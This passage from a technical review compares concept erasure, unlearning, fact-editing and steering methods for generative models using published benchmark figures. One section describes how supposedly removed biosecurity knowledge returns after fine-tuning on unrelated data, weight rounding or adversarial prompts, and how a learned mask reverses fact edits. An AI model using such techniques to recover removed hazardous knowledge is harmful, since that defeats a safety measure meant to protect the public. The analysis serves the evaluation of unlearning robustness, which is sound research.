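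Results for single concepts need some caution. After "seal" had been erased, CLIP recognized seals more often than before, with a rise from 53% to 68% for ESD and 74% for UCE. The averages are more reliable. This table gives them as percentages for two groups, with a combined score (the harmonic mean) that rewards removing the concept and its paraphrases while keeping its neighbors:

| Group and method | Erased concept | Paraphrases | Similar concepts | Combined score |
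|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 61.7 |
| Objects, UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 49.3 |
| Artists, ESD | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| Artists, UCE | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 |

ESD did better on objects and on broader and narrower categories (62.4 against 51.1 for UCE), while UCE did better on artists and on pairs (77.9 against 68.5 for ESD). ESD trains through the denoiser, but this did not reliably make it generalize better. UCE suppressed more paraphrases for both artists and pairs. For pairs, CLIP recognized 31.4% of the paraphrases with UCE and 41.3% with ESD.

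UCE preserved similar concepts better on average in all three groups with complete results. However, eleven participants who compared images of concepts that should have been preserved generally preferred the original model's images to UCE's for their quality and lack of distortion.

When the researchers added similar concepts, such as tigers and panthers, to the list of things to preserve, those animals came out better, but cats also began to reappear.

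### Why other benchmarks rank them differently

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, such as "small red metallic chair." Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, counted exposed body parts in pictures from 4,703 prompts after each method had erased nudity. For FID, a measure of image quality, lower is better:

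| Test | Unedited | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects recognized (%) | 92.7 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| Other objects recognized (%) | 92.2 | 53.9 | 66.9 |
| Exposed body parts detected | 665 | 123 | 182 |
| Image quality on ordinary prompts (FID) | 17.00 | 18.23 | 17.52 |

ESD removed more nudity with a small loss in quality, similar to its results on cats. In the test by Saha and colleagues, UCE was slightly better at erasing objects and much better at preserving others. A difference in edit strength can't explain why UCE led on both measures, so the local formula was the better edit, at least on these prompts.

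These comparisons don't isolate the objective either. UCE explicitly protects a list of concepts and basic ESD doesn't, which could explain why UCE usually preserves neighboring concepts better. UCE uses only text vectors, whereas ESD learns from images it generates during training. The methods may also edit different weights. *Erasing More Than Intended?* describes ESD as fine-tuning the denoiser, but Saha and colleagues list it among methods that fine-tune the cross-attention layers. All the studies used default or recommended settings, so none compares the methods at equal strength. UCE is clearly faster, though, erasing one concept in about 4 seconds compared with 53 minutes for ESD.

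### Whether the knowledge is gone

An edited model that fails a test may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. If the knowledge comes back after a further change that adds no information about the topic, it must still have been in the weights. *RepSelect* (2026) notes that two popular benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, don't test whether removed knowledge returns after further training.

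Fan and colleagues did test this. For Qwen2.5-14B, these are the scores on the removed topic as percentages:

| Later change to the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 32 |
| Training on math problems | 60 | 32 |
| Training on judging whether one sentence implies another | 70 | 35 |
| Training on classifying movie reviews | 53 | 36 |
| Training on text about the removed topic | 69 | 79 |
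| Rounding the weights to save memory | 36 | 29 |

Movie reviews contain no information about biosecurity, so the NPO model must have kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Some of the recovery probably came from repairing general damage from NPO, but even then the model still had the knowledge. Similarly, on MUSE, which tests memory of books, rounding the weights more coarsely raised an NPO model's score on the removed books from 2.1 to 30.3, although rounding adds no information about any book. Rounding had no such effect on WMDP.

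The RMU model barely changed after training on unrelated text. This is weak evidence of real removal, because unrelated text seldom triggers the altered response, so training on it does little to undo the edit. Training on the removed topic restored more in the RMU model than in the NPO model. That result alone is ambiguous, because such text could also teach the material again. A useful control would be a model that had never learned the topic. If the RMU model improved much faster than the control, it must have kept some of the knowledge.

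A more direct reason for doubt is that RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers unchanged, so any facts stored in those layers are still there. *The WMDP Benchmark* says that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it," and found that training on the forget set restored performance. In the same paper, linear classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models did little better than chance at identifying the right answers. This shows that the edited models don't compute the answers in a linearly readable form, but it can't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights, because the later layers never receive their usual input.

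Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally held up better than RMU against altered prompts designed to draw out the removed knowledge, the opposite of the result under unrelated training. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because models edited with those three methods had become worse at generating text, in which case the result is not evidence of better removal.

Suppression is easier to see in the image generators. When Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle," narrower prompts such as "car" still produced its members in more than 80% of cases across six categories. UCE changes only how the denoiser processes certain words, so it leaves most of the model's ability to draw a car intact. ESD could in principle remove that ability, but its loss covers only prompts that name the erased concept.

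*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for RMU's weakness that doesn't depend on which layer carries the loss. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and RMU makes large changes along these dominant directions, which later training easily reverses. The proposed variant computes the forget loss only after projecting the activation onto the minor directions:

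$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{x \in \text{forget}} \sum_t \left\| P_{\perp} h_\ell(t) - c\,u \right\|^2,$$

where $t$ runs over tokens and $P_\perp$ is the projection. The loss remains at one layer and only the directions change. Another variant of RMU, TAR, prepares for later training by simulating it during unlearning. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, TAR made the edit more persistent and reduced correct free-form answers on the removed topic to zero, but it also did much more harm than RMU to the model's other free-form answers.

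## Do local fits explain why edits fail to generalize?

Rodríguez and colleagues blame layer-by-layer fitting for the poor generalization of earlier steering methods. Their experiments show that jointly fitted maps often steer better on new prompts, but that alone doesn't establish the claim. An edit can do badly on new prompts because it works only on the texts it was fitted to, or because it is too weak everywhere. The toxicity tests score only new prompts, so they can't distinguish between these two problems.

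"Poor generalization" can refer to several failures. A fact edit may fail when a user rephrases the question, or when the new fact is one step in a longer chain of reasoning. It may disappear after many later edits, or it may damage the model's general ability. A steering map fitted to one kind of text may fail in a new domain. Local fitting could cause some of these failures but not others.

### The test that would settle it

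A decisive experiment would compare independent, sequential and joint fits with the same layers, parameters, data and loss at each layer. It would retune the strength of each edit so that all three had the same effect on the fitting data, then measure each kind of failure separately. If separate fitting causes poor generalization, joint fitting should narrow the gap in success rate between the fitting inputs and new ones. A rise from 60% to 80% on new inputs, with the fitting inputs steady at 90%, would support the claim. If success instead rose from 80% to 90% on the fitting inputs and from 50% to 60% on new ones, the gap would be unchanged, and the result would only show that the joint edit was stronger.

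No experiment covered so far meets all these conditions:

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT, independent or sequential | maps, layers, sentences | no joint fit, strength not matched |
| LinEAS or Linear-AcT on one layer type | maps, layers, sentences | different fitting procedure, strength not matched |
| One layer or all layers on AxBench | model, data, mostly the loss | adds edited layers as well as coordination |
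| Dependent or independent layers in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | editor, layers, facts | no joint fit |
| DOW-KE's ablation against AlphaEdit | layers, facts, specificity | moves the loss to the output |
| BLUE or MEMIT | weight formula, facts | changes the targets and the number of layers |

The first and fourth comparisons come closest to changing only the coupling between layers, and the differences were small in both. This is some evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from joint fitting.

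### Long runs of edits

Fine-tuning is a useful check because its loss is computed at the output. If local objectives were the main problem, fine-tuning should avoid it, yet researchers have long treated fine-tuning as a weak way to edit facts. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced this poor reputation to the order of training. Existing code used what they call depth-first training, in which the model trains on one fact until it has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing through the whole set of facts several times.

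Yang and colleagues changed the order while keeping the batch size at one and the other settings constant. Their main example is FT-M, which fine-tunes selected weights to make the whole new answer more probable. The last column divides success on rephrasings by success on the edited prompts, as a rough measure of how well the surviving edits carry over:

| Model and dataset | Edited prompts, depth-first → breadth-first (%) | Rephrasings (%) | Ratio (%) |
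|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 89 → 92 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 80.0 → 99.9 | 52.6 → 75.1 | 66 → 75 |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 60 → 84 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 59.7 → 99.9 | 25.6 → 59.1 | 43 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 59 → 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 67.7 → 99.9 | 25.6 → 35.4 | 38 → 35 |

In the first row, generalization improved mostly because the model remembered more of the edits. If the ratio had stayed at 89%, generalization would still have risen to 89%, which is about nine-tenths of the actual gain. Yang and colleagues also divided 1,000 facts into five groups and tracked how much of each group the model kept. It kept 51% of the first group and 96% of the last after depth-first training, but 97% to 99% of every group after breadth-first training. On Mistral, and on Qwen with zsRE,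 the ratio rose too, so the order of training also affected how well the remembered edits generalized.

*Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when tuning a single feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-7B. Each fact received up to 30 training steps, split across different numbers of passes. With all 30 steps in one pass, the model correctly answered 75.7% of edited prompts and 73.3% of rephrasings. Two passes of 15 steps raised these figures to 93.9% and 89.9%, and thirty passes of one step raised them to 99.8% and 93.3%.

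An output loss is therefore not sufficient. FT-L, an older variant that trains only on the last token of the answer, got almost no edited prompts right in either order. Editing can also work without coordinating many layers. LocFT-BF, which Yang and colleagues built on breadth-first training, tunes weights in only one layer. After 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, it answered 99.8% of edited prompts and 57.6% of rephrasings correctly, while general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

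Breadth-first training needs all the facts at once, or another round of training on the accumulated set when more arrive, which gives it an advantage over editors that process facts in sequence. Still, the experiment shows that later edits overwrite earlier ones even under an output loss, so local fitting is unlikely to be the main cause of failures in long runs.

### General ability and the number of layers

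To choose where LocFT-BF should edit, Yang and colleagues tuned 160 locations in Llama-3-8B one at a time. In each of the 32 layers, they tested the whole layer, the attention block, the feed-forward block and two of the feed-forward block's matrices. The model could learn the edits at almost every location. Across the three models they tested, edits generalized best when made in early layers, such as 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The models best kept their general ability when only a single feed-forward matrix was tuned, especially in a later layer.

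They also tried tuning several layers together and the whole model, but dropped both because of poor performance and damage to general ability. They give no figures for several layers. An appendix does compare LocFT-BF with full fine-tuning after 3,000 edits, with both methods running in the same training library. Each pair gives success on rephrasings, then general ability, which is an average over five tasks:

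| Model and dataset | LocFT-BF, one layer | Full fine-tuning | General ability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 79.1 / 56.0 | 87.6 / 40.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 71.5 / 56.6 | 95.1 / 31.5 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 71.4 / 41.4 | 87.4 / 16.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 58.6 / 41.7 | 95.7 / 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 75.7 / 60.8 | 84.7 / 59.1 | 58.5 |
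| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 41.8 / 59.3 | 76.2 / 53.5 | 58.5 |

One-layer tuning does better on general ability, but full fine-tuning, which trains all the layers jointly on the output, generalized better to rephrasings in every row. This fits the claim about local fits, but a simpler explanation may be that full fine-tuning changes more of the model. In Llama, LocFT-BF changes less than 1% of the weights, and even within one layer, tuning more of the weights tended to improve generalization.

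For fact edits, however, local fitting is an unlikely cause of lost general ability. The most global fit did by far the most damage to Llama and Mistral, though much less to Qwen. The number of weights an edit changes and the batch size seem to matter more, since larger batches substantially reduced the damage from FT-M.

For steering, local fitting is a plausible cause, since double counting may explain why CAA at every layer ruined general ability.

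### Rephrased questions and lenient tests

Some of the gap in performance between edited and rephrased questions comes from the tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers, one edit at a time. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

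Earlier tests often used teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one. A wrong first word then can't lead the model astray. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time for Llama-3-8B, using the original edited questions:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
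|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, output cut to length | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Model writes every token, output cut to length | 96.7 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Same output, scored by a judge model | 95.4 | 88.6 | 100.0 |
| Model decides when to stop, scored by a judge model | 47.8 | 46.1 | 20.2 |

Most of the drop came from letting the model generate until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. Earlier editing code had left out the token that marks the end of an answer. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* restores it for every method it tests. FT-M's score dropped the most, even though its loss is computed on the model's output, so local fitting can't be the general explanation.

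Under the stricter test, with task instructions added to the questions, the gap between edited prompts and rephrasings depended more on the dataset than on the method. These are success rates for single edits to Llama-3-8B, first on edited prompts and then on rephrasings:

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 82.0 / 78.9 | 87.7 / 49.1 | 69.1 / 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 80.3 / 78.1 | 88.2 / 55.7 | 64.9 / 56.6 |
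| FT-M | 70.6 / 69.8 | 91.6 / 61.3 | 56.0 / 57.6 |

FT-M had the smallest gap on all three datasets, which gives the output loss some support. But every method had almost no gap on zsRE and lost at least 30 points on CounterFact.

CounterFact is harder because its "rephrasings" put unrelated text in front of the original prompt. MEMIT's random prefixes cover this case, while the basic version of LocFT-BF trains on the bare prompt. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT answered 48.5% of the altered prompts and LocFT-BF answered 33.2%, even though LocFT-BF had learned far more of the edits. Adding five random prefixes per fact raised LocFT-BF to 50.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same change raised it from 11.8% to 44.9%, with the tuned layer and output loss unchanged.

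Small details of the code can matter just as much. Running LocFT-BF in a different training library, without the added prefixes, raised its score on Llama-3-8B from 33.2% to 71.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that one reason is how the two versions average the loss over tokens. When two versions of the same method differ this much, it is risky to credit the objective for a gap of a few points between different methods.

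Local fitting remains a plausible reason that edits fail on rephrasings. The best evidence is DOW-KE's 5.5-point gain at matched specificity, but that gain is small compared with the effect of more varied training prompts.

### When the old fact remains

An edited model may give the new answer while still storing the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo ROME and MEMIT edits without knowing the facts involved. They trained a single mask that sets selected entries of an edited weight matrix to zero, then applied it to edits not used in training. In three models, zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the entries made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of these edits. Without the mask, this was true of at most 7%.

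The edits seem to rely on excess attention. Holmov and colleagues measured how much each block contributed to the answer in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2. In the edited models, attention blocks in later layers contributed far more than usual to the new answer, while most later feed-forward blocks changed little. The mask removed the extra attention. When the researchers kept it on while making new edits with ROME, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

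They think ROME and MEMIT produce a signal strong enough to drown out the old fact without erasing it. They suggest this is why edits don't spread to related facts, though they don't test related facts in these experiments.

The local weight formula may not be the cause of the edited answers' excessively high probability, because ROME already uses an output loss to find its target. In GPT-2 XL, edited answers reached an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. Training the weights directly on the same loss might produce an equally strong signal.

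Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found other signs that edits are shallow. For example, they edited a model to say that Danielle Darrieux's native language is English, then asked it to complete a sentence saying what her native language is not. After 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts, but also to 69.4% of negated prompts, for which that answer is wrong. On zsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%.

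According to the abstract, current methods collapse on such questions, but on a third dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts. The main results also lack a control testing unedited models on negation, which may be difficult for language models even without edits.

A true-or-false test gives stronger evidence. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B, the model produced the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time but judged the new statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. This is consistent with the old fact remaining available. All nine editors in the study use the locate-then-edit approach, so the study can't show whether an end-to-end fit would do better.

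### Questions with several steps

Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, and a user asks for the capital of the country where Picasso was born. The model must work out that the country is Spain and then look up its capital. ROME and MEMIT usually edit early layers, where the word "Spain" in a prompt triggers the new fact. This question doesn't contain the word, and by the time the model has inferred Spain, the computation has passed the edited layers. The model then looks up the capital in deeper feed-forward layers, which still give Madrid. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes this second lookup and uses the Hartford edit as an example.

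If this account is right, early edits should work better when the new fact is the first step, and late edits when it is the second. *CaKE* (2025) reports this pattern. ROME did worse on second-step facts, while WISE, which makes its edit in later layers, did worse on first-step facts.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found the same trade-off by moving a single edit through the layers. It proposes storing copies of the fact at several depths, for example in layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96.3%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 32%. Rank-one edits are solved locally, so local fits can help with these questions when they are in the right layers, although most of the questions still failed.

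An output loss doesn't solve the problem either. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested ordinary fine-tuning on two-step questions. Fine-tuning was right 81% to 89% of the time when the new fact supplied the final answer, but only about 30% of the time when it supplied the intermediate step. CaKE's success rate on the intermediate-step questions was similar.

The paper argues that these edits fail to generalize because fine-tuning teaches the model to output the new name without changing the internal representation that the next step uses. In Qwen2.5, fine-tuning left the activation at the intermediate step as far from the new entity's activation as it was before the edit. The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, moved the activation to the new entity's before the next step used it, and scored higher on these questions than the original model did with its own knowledge.

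This failure is also different from trouble with rephrasing. Fu and colleagues' best training schedule reached 93.3% on rephrasings but only 46.9% on questions that required reasoning with the new fact.

Local fitting is therefore an unlikely main cause of multi-step failures. There is better evidence that edits fail because they change the wrong layers, or store the fact in a form that the next step can't use. A joint fit could correct either problem if its training data included multi-step questions, but single-step questions alone provide little training signal for doing so.

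### Steering on new prompts

The claim that local methods ignore later layers has more support in steering, even when only one layer is edited. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked why a CAA vector sometimes pushes a model's behavior the wrong way. They suspected that a small part of the vector lies along directions that later layers are extremely sensitive to.

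To find these directions, they chose a token that signals the desired behavior and defined a loss $L(v)$ as its average negative log-probability when the vector $v$ is active. The second derivatives of $L$ form a matrix,

$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v) \approx \alpha^2\,\mathbb E_x\!\left[J_x^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p_x)-p_xp_x^{\top}\right)J_x\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $J_x$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores on prompt $x$, and $p_x$ is the predicted distribution. (The approximation leaves out the curvature of the later layers.) The expression inside the average is essentially the matrix $G$ that FishBack uses to measure side effects.

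The eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues are the "sharp" directions. Azizi and colleagues estimated the top 15, $e_1,\dots,e_{15}$, from 12 prompts and removed them from the CAA vector:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15}(e_i^{\top}v)\,e_i.$$

This removed only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. A random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in 15 of roughly 4,000 directions, so CAA vectors align with these directions more than chance would predict.

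The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 tests of generated text, which covered three models and three behaviors. The largest differences came from vectors meant to make models refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of these requests without steering, 36% to 44% with CAA, and 88% to 98% with the cleaned vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 24% to 52%, and 74% to 76%. The refusal rates for Mistral are less reliable because keyword-based scoring counted 12% of the unsteered answers as refusals, while a judge model counted 52%.

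The paper's claim that sharp directions reverse behavior in every condition is weaker. The paper counts a failure whenever the undesired token is more probable than the desired one after steering, even if steering didn't cause this. By this measure, the sharp part of the vector failed on 53% to 100% of inputs, but random vectors also failed on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The improvement in generated text is better evidence.

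These tests change little except the part of the vector that later layers are most sensitive to. Together with the one-layer results on AxBench, they show that a local loss causes some steering failures on new prompts. They don't support the further claim about fitting layers separately, because each edit changes only one layer.

Separate fitting is a plausible explanation for why edits fail to generalize to new domains, but this has not been shown. LinEAS learned from toxic comments and often beat Linear-AcT on prompts from other datasets, as the claim predicts. However, a larger fitting set removed much of LinEAS's lead, which suggests that separate fitting is not the main obstacle.
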